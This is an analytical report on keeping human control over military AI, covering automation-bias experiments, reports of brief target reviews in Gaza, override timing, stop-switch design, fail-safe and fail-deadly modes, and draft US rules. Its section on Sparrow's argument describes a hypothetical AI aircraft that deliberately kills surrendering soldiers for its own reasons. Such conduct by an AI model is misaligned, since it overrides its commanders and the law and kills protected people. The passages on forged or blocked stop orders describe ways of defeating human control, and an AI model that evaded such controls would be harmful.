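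A more accurate classifier makes fewer mistakes, but they are harder for its supervisor to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. That alone is not a reason to prefer less accurate software. If a machine errs 10% of the time and its supervisor catches 80% of the errors, 2% of its recommendations are uncaught errors. A machine that errs 1% of the time leaves only 1% even if its supervisor catches none.

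The harder problem is taking over when the machine stops working. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch and colleagues ranked the systems in each experiment by how much of the work they automated. More automation went with better performance while the machine worked (a rank correlation of +0.51, on a scale from −1 to +1) and worse performance after it broke down (−0.34).

The trade-off was steeper when a system went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared both kinds of system, the correlations were +0.68 and −0.90, although the second figure seems to rest on only two of the experiments. This gives some support to using a battery screen that shows an officer what is in the sky without recommending a shot. But most of the participants were students, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that data from such experiments can predict how people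 perform in a complex system.

Keeping the final decision may also help people stay alert. In an experiment reported in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets, and pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they controlled weapon release than when the system was fully automated.

Skills can also fade. Dobos and colleagues discuss the philosopher Shannon Vallor's worry about "moral deskilling", in which people who seldom make hard ethical choices get worse at making them. They offer no measurements, and an experiment would take years to detect the loss. The battery's commander can guard against the more ordinary loss of skill in identifying aircraft by having officers do it on some nights with the classifier's labels hidden.

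### What experiments have found

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds, each with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

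People with the least background in AI changed 20% of their answers after AI advice. The rate peaked at 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overestimate how much they know. Participants who got every practice round wrong changed over 25% of their answers, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, and these rates show over-reliance on the aid only indirectly.

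Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. Cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed 8.5% of their answers when told it had undergone "extensive testing" and 4.6% when told testing was still under way, while civilians barely distinguished between the two.

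The cadets' training may explain the gap, but Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove it, because the civilians took part three years earlier and knew less about AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion by far the bigger problem. That figure looks too high because the analysis seems to include trials in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. The cadets did five easier rounds each and got AI advice in about 44% of them, or roughly 520 trials, and the analysis covers 516. A cadet who was right from the start and then saw correct advice had nothing to change, but would count as having rejected it.

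Dobos and colleagues put 81 Australian officer cadets in charge of a simulated remote gun. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a person who appeared. Some clips had labels like those from image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions. In one set of clips, cadets were much more likely to decide wrongly when the person held a camera instead of a rifle, and a correct label did not measurably improve their decisions. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may be why the cadets ignored them.

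The largest military experiment used a replica of a real targeting system. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to Shereshevsky's summary in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if they expected many civilian casualties. More detailed information removed the gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is one study with clear limitations.

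This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to machines. But comparing approval rates for two sources doesn't measure how many wrong targets people catch. An officer who approved 90% of the bad targets from human analysts and 80% of those from software would be averse to algorithms but still a poor safeguard.

People in other experiments have also relied heavily on bad advice. The Houston Herald describes a drone-warfare simulation in which an AI gave random advice about whether a target was an enemy. The researchers had reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. When the AI disagreed with them, participants still reversed their choice 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in another, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. Language models may encourage reliance that builds more gradually. Defense One (2026) reports that Wharton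 researchers found that users spent less and less time checking a model's results and sometimes followed its judgment even when they knew it was wrong.

The drone simulation and the Australian experiment most likely produced different results because the cadets could see the rifle or camera for themselves, while participants in the simulation were unsure what they had seen. If so, supervision should work better at a battery with a clear camera picture than in a headquarters where officers approve people as targets knowing them only from a file. The *Black Box Warfare* results don't fit this explanation neatly, because those participants also depended on a file.

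Laboratory studies may understate or overstate how well officers catch an AI's mistakes in wartime. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* points out that volunteers face no consequences for wrong answers, so they may agree with an AI more readily than they would at work. But volunteers also know they are being studied and make perhaps a dozen decisions, so they may be more careful than an officer on the two-hundredth approval of a shift.

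### The Gaza reports

The reports of 20-second reviews in Gaza come mainly from an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, which relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, and that the military knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If both figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. At 20 seconds per person, one officer could review the whole list in about 206 hours.

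The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described its systems as tools that help analysts, and said analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal definition and the military's own rules. Defenders also point to procedure. An article in *JUSTICE* says only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence, quotes a legal scholar who says commanders may disregard the Gospel system's recommendations.

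These replies describe who is supposed to decide and what they are supposed to check, but not how long the checks took. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues think the accounts of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. They think the way the military used Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. But commanders could have accepted a low level of confidence and officers could still have reviewed the results hastily.

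The military could settle much of this by publishing how long reviewers spent on each recommendation and what share they rejected. Without those records, the claim that reviews were short remains a serious allegation from several insiders, and there is no public evidence of how common short reviews were.

Even a reviewer who rejected every mistaken target would not limit the number of lawful strikes. Armies have often held back partly because they could not find everything the law allowed them to attack. AI can remove this constraint by finding targets faster. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day.

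### How many mistakes get through

The basic calculation is simple:

**Wrong approvals** = recommendations × machine's error rate × (1 − supervisor's catch rate)

Suppose a headquarters receives 60 recommended targets in a shift, and six of them (10%) are wrong. If the reviewing officer catches 80% of the wrong ones, an average of 1.2 wrong targets pass review each shift.

The catch rate will probably fall as the officer gets busier. One simple assumption is that it equals *t* ÷ (*t* + 2), where *t* is the number of minutes spent on each recommendation. Two minutes then catches half of the mistakes and eight minutes catches 80%. The formula is invented for illustration, and a real headquarters would have to measure its own. For one officer working an eight-hour shift without breaks, it gives:

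| Recommendations | Time for each | Catch rate | Wrong recommendations | Wrong approvals | Wrong share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8 minutes | 80% | 6 | 1.2 | 2.2% |
| 120 | 4 minutes | 67% | 12 | 4 | 3.6% |
| 240 | 2 minutes | 50% | 24 | 12 | 5.3% |
| 480 | 1 minute | 33% | 48 | 32 | 6.9% |
| 1,440 | 20 seconds | 14% | 144 | 123 | 8.7% |

The number of recommendations rises 24-fold from the top row to the bottom, but the number of wrong approvals rises about a hundredfold. With no review, 10% of approvals would be wrong, so the 20-second check lowers that share only slightly.

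The last column assumes that the officer approves every correct recommendation. If the officer mistakenly rejects 5% of them, the officer in the top row blocks 2.7 good targets along with 4.8 bad ones. If a software update then cut the machine's error rate to 1%, the officer would block about 0.5 bad targets per shift and about 3 good ones, so roughly six out of seven rejections would be mistakes. An officer who gets feedback will learn to object less, which is sensible on average but makes the officer more likely to miss the rare real error. Whether the officer is still worth having depends on how much worse it is to hit a wrong target than to lose a good one.

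### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

An obvious way to keep supervisors' judgment independent is to make them answer before they see the machine's answer. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested this with 86 people recruited online, who judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. In one condition, its answer appeared with the photographs. In another, participants answered first, saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs, and could then change their own.

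| Share of all decisions | AI's answer shown with the photographs | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice after seeing it | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Made the AI's mistake before seeing any advice | Not applicable | 1.92% |
| Rejected right advice | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Correct overall | 92.3% | 93.2% |

When people answered first, they accepted wrong advice less than half as often, but they didn't catch more of the AI's mistakes. They caught 62%, compared with about 72% when the AI's answer was shown. They got no warning when they had made the same mistake as the AI. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

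The participants' first answers would have caught 74% of the AI's mistakes. They caught fewer in the end because some people abandoned a right answer when they learned that the AI disagreed. A commander could therefore still have people answer before they see the AI's answer, but treat any disagreement as a reason to hold fire and get more information. In this experiment, that would have sent about 15% of cases for another look. When the person and the AI agreed, they were wrong only about 2% of the time. The battery's officer has time for this with a propeller drone but not with a fast missile.

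Letting people choose when to see advice did not raise accuracy in another of the team's experiments. Explanations reduced aversion in *Black Box Warfare*, but in some other studies they increased reliance on wrong advice. Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026), in *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, warn that such remedies can backfire by implying that the AI suits the operator's task better than it does.

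### Separating the analyst from the approver

An armed force can have an analyst examine the evidence and a second person approve the strike. If each independently catches 80% of mistakes, only 4% get past both. If the approver sees only that the analyst said yes, close to 20% could still get through, and each may be less careful because the other is there.

Each experiment described here tested one person with one adviser, so none provides direct evidence about this remedy. The Vincennes incident is a reason for caution, because one crew member's false report that an aircraft is descending can mislead everyone who relies on it. For the remedy to help much, the approver needs a different source of information from the analyst's and should record a view before seeing the analyst's.

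### Training on known failures

The West Point results fit the idea that training helps. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this more directly in 2008, with only 24 people, who used a decision aid to diagnose faults in a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, but still not thoroughly enough.

Trainers need examples of real failures. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* recommends appointing a responsible-AI officer in each unit to record both system flaws and user mistakes. At the battery, officers could study every bird, balloon and friendly drone that the classifier had mislabelled. They should also see cases in which an officer wrongly overruled it, or the training may replace automation bias with aversion to the machine. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argue that more oversight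 of the technology will not by itself prevent misuse, and that commanders need to understand the AI systems they work with well enough to challenge them.

A commander can check whether training has worked by planting known errors among the real recommendations, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans. The planted targets need a separate safeguard that prevents anyone from firing at them. If officers catch 24 out of 30 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between about 61% and 92%. This estimate is imprecise, but it is better than assuming that officers catch everything. Planting errors also makes them more frequent, which should help officers stay alert.

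### Limiting the workload

The reasoning for limiting workload is the clearest, but little direct military evidence supports it. Under the formula above, a commander who wants an 80% catch rate must allow eight minutes for each recommendation. One officer can then review 60 recommendations in a shift, so 1,440 recommendations would require 24 officers, and more if they are rotated before their attention fades.

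The limit has to apply to the software's output or the number of strikes. Otherwise, recommendations will queue up and officers will be tempted to hurry. A headquarters could hold each recommendation until someone has time to review it, and drop it if the information gets too old. Commanders would lose some real targets this way. They could lose fewer by reviewing the most urgent recommendations first, or by adding reviewers before they add software that finds more targets.

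## What an override needs in order to work

A supervisor who notices a machine's mistake still has to stop it. An override is any means by which a person can halt, change or take over a system's action, and it works only if:

**time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit the order + time to halt < time until the action cannot be undone**

An override can succeed with only seconds to spare. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre recounts an incident from the 1999 air war over Kosovo in which the crew of an American F-15E launched a remotely steered weapon at the reported position of a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the weapon's camera picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. The weapons officer took about nine seconds to notice and decide, then steered the weapon into an empty field with three seconds left. If the picture had cleared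 four seconds later, an equally alert officer would probably have hit the church.

Any of the four steps can fail on its own. Reportedly, an analyst raised a warning years before the strike on Minab and it never reached the people choosing targets, so a faster stop button would not have helped.

### The battery's stop switch

Suppose the air-defence battery's firing mode is on and an officer sits beside the gun with a wired stop switch. The figures are again only illustrative. The gun starts aiming when a label appears and fires 2 seconds later, and nobody can recall the shells after that. The officer takes 2 seconds to notice the label and 10 to study the camera picture, and the stop signal takes 1 more to reach the gun and halt it, for a total of 13 seconds. So although the officer is on the loop, they can't prevent the first wrong shot.

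The commander could fix this by making the gun wait 12 seconds after each label. It would then fire after 14 seconds, one second more than the officer needs. Whether the station can safely wait that long depends on the threat.

| Threat | Spare time in firing mode | Spare time with a 12-second wait |
|---|---|---|
| Propeller drone | 87 s | 75 s |
| Jet-powered drone | 20 s | 8 s |
| Missile | 1 s | None; the gun fires about 11 s too late |

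The software could drop the wait for anything closing at missile speed. No helicopter flies that fast, although a friendly jet can.

The delay protects a stray helicopter on a quiet night, when the officer has only one label to check. It is much less useful in a raid. If 16 propeller drones appear together, the officer has less than a second to look at each one before the gun starts firing.

### How harm builds up before anyone intervenes

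An override that comes too late for the first shot can still prevent the next ones. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system could do before a person corrects it. In simple form:

**Harm before the halt = harm per engagement × engagements per minute × minutes until someone intervenes**

Suppose a software fault makes the battery label every aircraft an enemy just as a large group of the army's own drones returns, and the gun fires every five seconds.

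| Who stops it | Time from first wrong shot to halt | Wrong shots |
|---|---|---|
| Officer beside the gun, watching | 13 seconds | 3 |
| Officer beside the gun, busy with something else | 1 minute | 12 |
| Headquarters, by radio | 3 minutes | 36 |
| Nobody; the sample order's limit of 40 engagements ends it | 3 minutes 15 seconds | 40 |

The limit of 40 hardly helps here, because the gun would not reach it until 15 seconds after headquarters would have intervened. A limit on the rate of fire would help more. For example, the gun could pause after every three shots until the officer pressed a button to continue. American regulators adopted similar pauses for stock exchanges after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% in minutes. These "circuit breakers" halt trading when prices fall too fast. Scharre points out that nobody can call a time-out in a war, so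 armed forces have to build such pauses into their own systems.

The number of wrong shots is the rate of fire multiplied by the delay before someone intervenes, so halving the rate limits harm as much as halving the delay. If the gun were limited to one shot every 30 seconds, the busy officer would stop it after 2 wrong shots instead of 12. That limit would let most of a mass raid through, so it suits quiet nights.

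The ammunition a weapon carries limits how many wrong targets it can hit. Scharre compares two weapons that hunt radars. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, but it destroys itself when it strikes, so it can hit only one wrong target. A reusable drone with the same sensor and several missiles could hit several, perhaps over a much larger area.

Approving each shot also limits the damage, because a person who sees one go wrong can withhold the next. Scharre credits the Patriot crews of 2003 with regaining control before the system hit many more aircraft, though they didn't prevent the first mistakes. Nobody can know how many an unsupervised Patriot would have shot down, but the argument holds for any fault that repeats.

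A working override is even more important when many units share the same software. If ten batteries had the fault and each had a busy officer, they would fire 120 wrong shots in the first minute. The first crew to notice therefore needs a quick way to warn the other nine.

### Eight things to build in

A trained operator must be able to read the system's status at a glance. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a repair tag hid the light that would have shown a closed valve, and a second indicator failed. The operators, facing some 2,000 alarms, took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find another that had stuck open. The battery's screen should show whether the gun is in firing mode, what it will shoot at next and how many seconds remain, because otherwise the officer may think the system is only giving advice.

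Switching the weapon on and off must be unambiguous. After a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, the US Army kept launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, this safeguard failed in the second shoot-down. A tactical director ordered the launchers to "ready", apparently meaning only to prepare them, and the change of status automatically triggered an engagement. Readiness and permission to fire should have separate controls, and an operator should be able to stop the weapon with one action but need two to restart it.

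Limits on time and area contain the harm when every other safeguard fails. They also stop a machine from carrying out an old order after circumstances have changed. A separate timer and position check should enforce them, so that a fault in the classifier can't also disable the limits.

Designers must decide in advance what the system does if it loses its link to its supervisors. Scharre distinguishes three possibilities for an uncrewed vehicle. A "fail-safe" vehicle attacks only targets that people have already approved. A "fail-dangerous" one may also use limited force to defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" one may look for new targets. If designers don't choose, the vehicle may continue unsupervised in whatever mode it was in.

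The system should ask for human input when it reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for, so that it doesn't force something strange, such as a weather balloon, into a familiar category. It also needs a default for when nobody answers, which for the battery is to hold fire. The threshold for asking needs tuning, because an officer who gets a hundred requests a night will start approving them unread.

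Protection against unauthorised use has to cover the override as well as the weapon. An enemy who could forge a stop order could disarm the battery, and one who could block a real order could keep a faulty gun firing. In 2015 two hackers showed they could remotely control the steering, transmission and brakes of some cars. Scharre notes that the crews of existing supervised weapons are usually close enough to disable them physically. Someone supervising from a distance depends on software, which an attack on the weapon may also have compromised. The battery's switch should therefore cut power to the firing circuit directly.

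Records let people correct a fault before it recurs. A useful log gives the time of each label, warning, switch press and halt, so investigators can see which step was slow. It should also include near misses. The day after the Tornado was shot down, the pilot of an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to the jet. Nobody died, but the incident was further evidence that Patriot batteries were misidentifying friendly aircraft.

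Finally, crews need to test the override regularly, including at night, under jamming and after every software update. Otherwise they may discover during an attack that an update has disconnected the switch, or that nobody on the shift remembers how to use it. One successful demonstration is weak evidence that the override is reliable. Engineers can test the wiring hundreds of times a night, but testing the officer as well requires realistic drills. If a crew runs one drill a week and the override works each time, it takes 29 weeks to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than one time in ten.

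### What the rules require

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 already covers much of this list. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct control, such as the power to override a machine, from indirect control, which is justified trust in how it will perform. It finds that the directive relies mainly on design and testing, but relies on direct control when a weapon can't complete an engagement as its operator intended. Part of the American reasoning is that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises control without much judgment.

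Congress may add to these requirements through the defence bill for 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the Senate committee's version, and *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) compares it with the House committee's. GovCon Exec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* summarises a study that NATO's research organisation released in January 2026.

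| Text | What it asks for | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Readable status; clear steps for switching on and off; limits of time and area; stopping or asking for input if the weapon can't keep to them; protection against tampering; realistic tests | 2023 version, with an update ordered |
| Senate committee's bill | Human supervision; a way to intervene or stop; a fail-safe that allows manual control; monitoring data; records of how the system selected targets; a repository of failures and near misses | Committee version, June 2026 |
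| House committee's bill | Procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and terminates the use of force; rules for software that recommends targets or plans | Committee version, summer 2026 |
| NATO study | 17 approaches, including design practices, situational awareness and training, applied throughout a system's life | Advice |

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the bill on 8 December, based on the version it reported in June and the one the House passed in July. Congress still had to pass the negotiated text. Basumallik and colleagues had warned that the final wording on autonomous weapons might differ substantially from both committees' versions, so the provisions in the table, which show what the committees wanted, may not become law.

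The Senate committee's list is the closest to an engineering specification. Taken literally, its supervision requirement would rule out a drone that loses contact after launch. But the Arms Control Association finds that the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons, so the committee probably didn't intend to ban such drones. The law would need to make clear whether limits set before launch count as supervision.

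O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, report that the Senate provision would block the removal of people from the "kill chain". That claim seems too strong, because the provision keeps the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which already allows a weapon to choose its own targets.

The House committee dealt with a different failure, in which everyone present assumes that somebody else will stop the machine. Naming the person responsible for terminating an attack takes little effort and would help with any system. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the committee also wanted the Pentagon's rules to cover software used for planning, developing targets, choosing weapons and recommending engagements. People using such software often have plenty of time to intervene before a strike, and the hard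 part is noticing the mistake.

The NATO study treats human control as a property of the people, machines and organisations together, and one that needs attention for as long as the system is in use. This view is useful because installing a stop button is not enough to ensure control. But the study's 17 approaches are hard to inspect, and a commander would still need to choose among them.

Underfunded testing and waivers could weaken even well-written clauses. The Senate committee wanted the Pentagon's operational test office to check that systems work against enemies who adapt, but that year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Basumallik and colleagues add that the Senate version left unclear whether officials could still waive the directive's review for urgent military need. The previous year's defence act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of such a waiver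 within 30 days.

None of these requirements sets a maximum time for an override, so a stop button that took five minutes to work could still meet them.

### A five-second minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to guarantee at least five seconds for a decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule if the mission required it, provided they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt. The group argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven.

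The figure is rough and rests partly on a laboratory study of how quickly people in automated cars grasp the traffic around them. Drivers know what cars look like, but the battery's officer may be looking at a blurred shape at night. The group also concedes that with ten seconds or less, the distinction between automatic and manual operation becomes meaningless. If so, five seconds is too short for the purpose.

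The paper uses the shooting down of the Tornado as its main example and says the Patriot crew had less than ten seconds. The British inquiry put the time at about a minute. If so, the crew had about twelve times the proposed minimum and still fired.

The proposal is also unclear about what happens when the five seconds end. If the weapon must keep waiting for approval, the rule puts a person in the loop, but if it may fire unless somebody objects, an officer who is looking away would be treated as having approved. The group says it aims to make human approval the norm, which suggests that the weapon must wait, but a statute would have to say so explicitly.

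The rule would change little at the battery. The officer has far more than five seconds for a propeller drone and more than enough for a jet-powered one, and the missile would fall under the exemption. The rule would mainly affect weapons that fire at once when they could wait, such as a drone attacking a parked truck. Someone would have to justify leaving people out of the decision in those cases. For the other cases, a better rule would require each armed force to measure how long its crews take to stop a particular weapon and show that they have more time than that.

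### When stopping is the mistake

Stopping a weapon can also kill people. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula argues that most proposed restrictions on autonomous weapons are well intentioned, but often ill informed and likely to put more lives at risk. The claim is about policy in general, but it also applies to an officer who switches off a working gun during a raid.

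Using the earlier figures, which treat one friendly aircraft shot down as equal to 50 attack drones let through, we can work out how likely a fault must be before the officer should stop the system. Suppose the officer suspects a fault that would destroy one friendly aircraft in the next minute. In a mass raid, stopping the system for that minute lets 12 drones through, so the officer should stop it only if the chance of a fault is above 24% (12 ÷ 50). On a quiet evening with one drone approaching, the threshold is 2% (1 ÷ 50). The commander should explain this to the officer beforehand, because an officer told only to "stop if in doubt" will stop the system too readily in a raid.

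A partial stop may avoid the choice. The American C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, automatically creates a no-fire sector around each friendly aircraft while it keeps protecting the rest of the base. A person also checks each target before the gun fires. At the battery, an officer worried about a helicopter to the north could block fire in that direction and leave the gun active to the south.

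Some systems have no safe way to stop. At Three Mile Island, an automatic shutdown ended the nuclear reaction within seconds, but the core stayed hot and still needed cooling. A drone carrying explosives has to come down somewhere. The F-15E crew over Kosovo were lucky to have an empty field within reach, but a drone's designers need to choose a place or method for bringing it down before anyone presses the button.

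Handing control to a person can also be dangerous. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was flying normally, and within eleven seconds the pilots had recognised that they had lost their speed readings. They then made a series of errors that stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. An officer who suddenly has to aim the battery's gun by hand could do worse than software with a minor fault.

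An enemy can also exploit an automatic stop. If the gun stopped whenever it lost contact with headquarters, a cheap jammer could disarm it just before a raid. Scharre accepts that a fail-deadly design may sometimes carry less overall risk for friendly forces, but wants commanders to weigh the danger of accidents and hacking first. As a compromise, the sample order has the gun stop if the wired switch fails but not if the radio link does. An enemy would have to reach the battery to cut that wire. This works for a gun with a crew beside it but less well for a drone 200 kilometres away, for which returning home automatically is usually safer than searching for new targets.

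### Who may hold the override

The operator can act fastest but may know the least about events elsewhere. Headquarters may know that a ceasefire has begun or that a helicopter has changed its route, but it needs longer to get an order through. Each can have a stop switch, provided that only the commander may turn the firing mode back on or widen its limits. More switches mean more wrong stops and more ways for an attacker to get in, so the headquarters switch needs a code that the enemy can't forge. Checking the code adds a little to the transmission time.

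The supplier's engineers should be able to warn the duty officer of a fault immediately, but the officer should decide whether to switch the system off. Suppose the engineers, who know the software best, discover that last night's update makes the classifier confuse friendly drones with enemy ones. Switching it off remotely would protect those drones within minutes, but the engineers can't see whether the station is under attack, and they have no authority over its defence.

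American policy now goes further in preventing suppliers from shutting off AI systems. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) explains that President Trump's June memorandum requires contract clauses to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy.

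### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The memorandum followed a public dispute over how far a supplier may limit the use of its software. In early 2026, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon refused any restriction beyond the law and its own policy. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers whose products an adversary could use to sabotage government systems.

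Anthropic sued. The government argued that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The first rulings differed, partly because the Pentagon had made the two designations under different laws. In March a federal court in California issued a preliminary injunction against one designation, and in April a federal appeals court refused to suspend the other. Neither ruling was a final decision on whether the designations were lawful.

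The dispute combined two powers that a contract can separate, the right to forbid a use and the technical ability to interfere with it. A supplier may forbid a use but have no technical means to prevent it, so it would have to go to court if the contract were breached. Another supplier may accept every lawful use and still be able to change the model through routine updates. The government's security argument is about the ability to interfere, and it has merit, because a commander can't plan an operation around software that a company might alter or withdraw halfway through. The military could deal with much of that risk by running a fixed, tested copy on its own network and deciding when to install updates.

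That would not settle who decides what the software may be used for. Anthropic argues that the maker knows where its product is unreliable and shouldn't have to supply it for work the maker considers unsafe. The Pentagon argues that elected officials and the officers under them must set the limits on military force, since a company answers to neither voters nor the chain of command. An armed force can respect both concerns by treating the supplier's warnings as evidence about the conditions in which the system works reliably, but if it disagrees with a warning, either the force or the supplier still has to give way.

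If the supplier's switch is removed and the supplier can't disable or repair a faulty classifier in the battery, the army needs its own people who can, at any hour. The contract should require the supplier to report a serious defect at once, and the duty officer needs to know what to do if a report arrives during a raid.

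## Who answers for a decision the machine made

Suppose the air-defence battery mistakes a civilian medical helicopter for an attack drone and shoots it down, killing the crew and a patient. The families may want an explanation, compensation or a criminal trial, and each has different requirements. A government can pay compensation even when no individual has committed a crime, and an officer can owe the families an explanation without deserving punishment.

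### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias wrote in 2004 of a "responsibility gap" that opens when a machine learns and adapts, because nobody then controls its behaviour well enough to be responsible for it. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made the best-known version of the argument about weapons. He imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. Nothing has malfunctioned. The AI knows they are surrendering and kills them for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow's argument runs as follows:

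1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise we treat our enemies "like vermin", and their relatives never learn who decided to kill them or why.
2. The designers are the wrong people to blame unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the machine could attack the wrong targets. If it learns from experience, they also can't predict its choices, much as parents can't predict what their grown-up children will do.
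3. The commander accepted a risk by sending the machine. But if it really chooses its own targets, the commander did not control the choice, and punishing the commander for it would be unfair.
4. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer, in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would matter morally as much as a soldier, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would gain nothing.
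5. Nobody is left to hold responsible, so using such a weapon is wrong.

Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but are too young to answer for what they do. He thinks having a person approve each attack would avoid the problem until faster combat and jamming made approval impractical. Even with that approval, he asks whether a pilot who fires because software wrongly marked an aircraft as hostile is responsible.

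Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than people often assume. He concedes that using a merely unpredictable weapon is like firing long-range artillery, where the commander answers for shells that land in the wrong place. The battery's classifier is unpredictable only in this sense. It can mislabel a helicopter, but it has no aims of its own and can't decide that killing the crew would be useful.

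### Answering for a risk

Himmelreich (2019) argues in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* that commanders control more than Sparrow allows. A commander may have no control over which target a machine attacks but still control whether anyone faces the risk of attack. Commanders control that risk if it would exist in all relevantly similar situations where they gave the order, and in none where they did not. The battery case meets this test because switching on the firing mode creates a risk that the gun will shoot down a helicopter without anyone's approval, and leaving the mode off removes that risk.

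Himmelreich limits this claim to commanders who had a real choice. A lieutenant under orders to switch on the firing mode has less to answer for than the general who gave the order. He also leaves aside what the commander knew, which matters a great deal in practice. In the earlier example, a new paint scheme raises the battery's rate of wrong shots from 1% to 30%. A commander who had no reason to suspect the change accepted only the smaller risk and can't fairly be blamed for the larger one, but someone who knew about the new paint and said nothing can be.

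Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject the comparison with child soldiers. They see no gap in responsibility for killings by the children whom the Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed in central Africa, because its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are responsible. Giving a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it is negligent, and they think giving one to a machine that can nearly make its own moral decisions is negligent too.

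One proposal for simpler machines is to assign responsibility for weapons as we do for bridges. A public authority decides how reliable a bridge must be, engineers build it to that standard, and drivers obey the posted limits. If the bridge collapses, the driver is to blame for taking a 7-ton truck over a bridge marked for 5 tons, or the builders are to blame for putting too much sand in the concrete. But if a flood expected once in 300 years brings it down, there may be nobody to blame. Similarly, a government would set the required reliability of a weapon, the manufacturer would meet it, and the commander would use the weapon only within its limits. Some civilians might still die without anyone being at fault.

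Simpson and Müller accept such deaths if the weapon puts civilians at less risk than an all-human force would and the risk is as low as technology allows. This is a good answer to Sparrow, who accepts that accidents happen in war but objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible. However, it relies on somebody setting a standard and checking that weapons meet it. Directive 3000.09 gives no figure for acceptable error, and rare failures are the hardest to measure.

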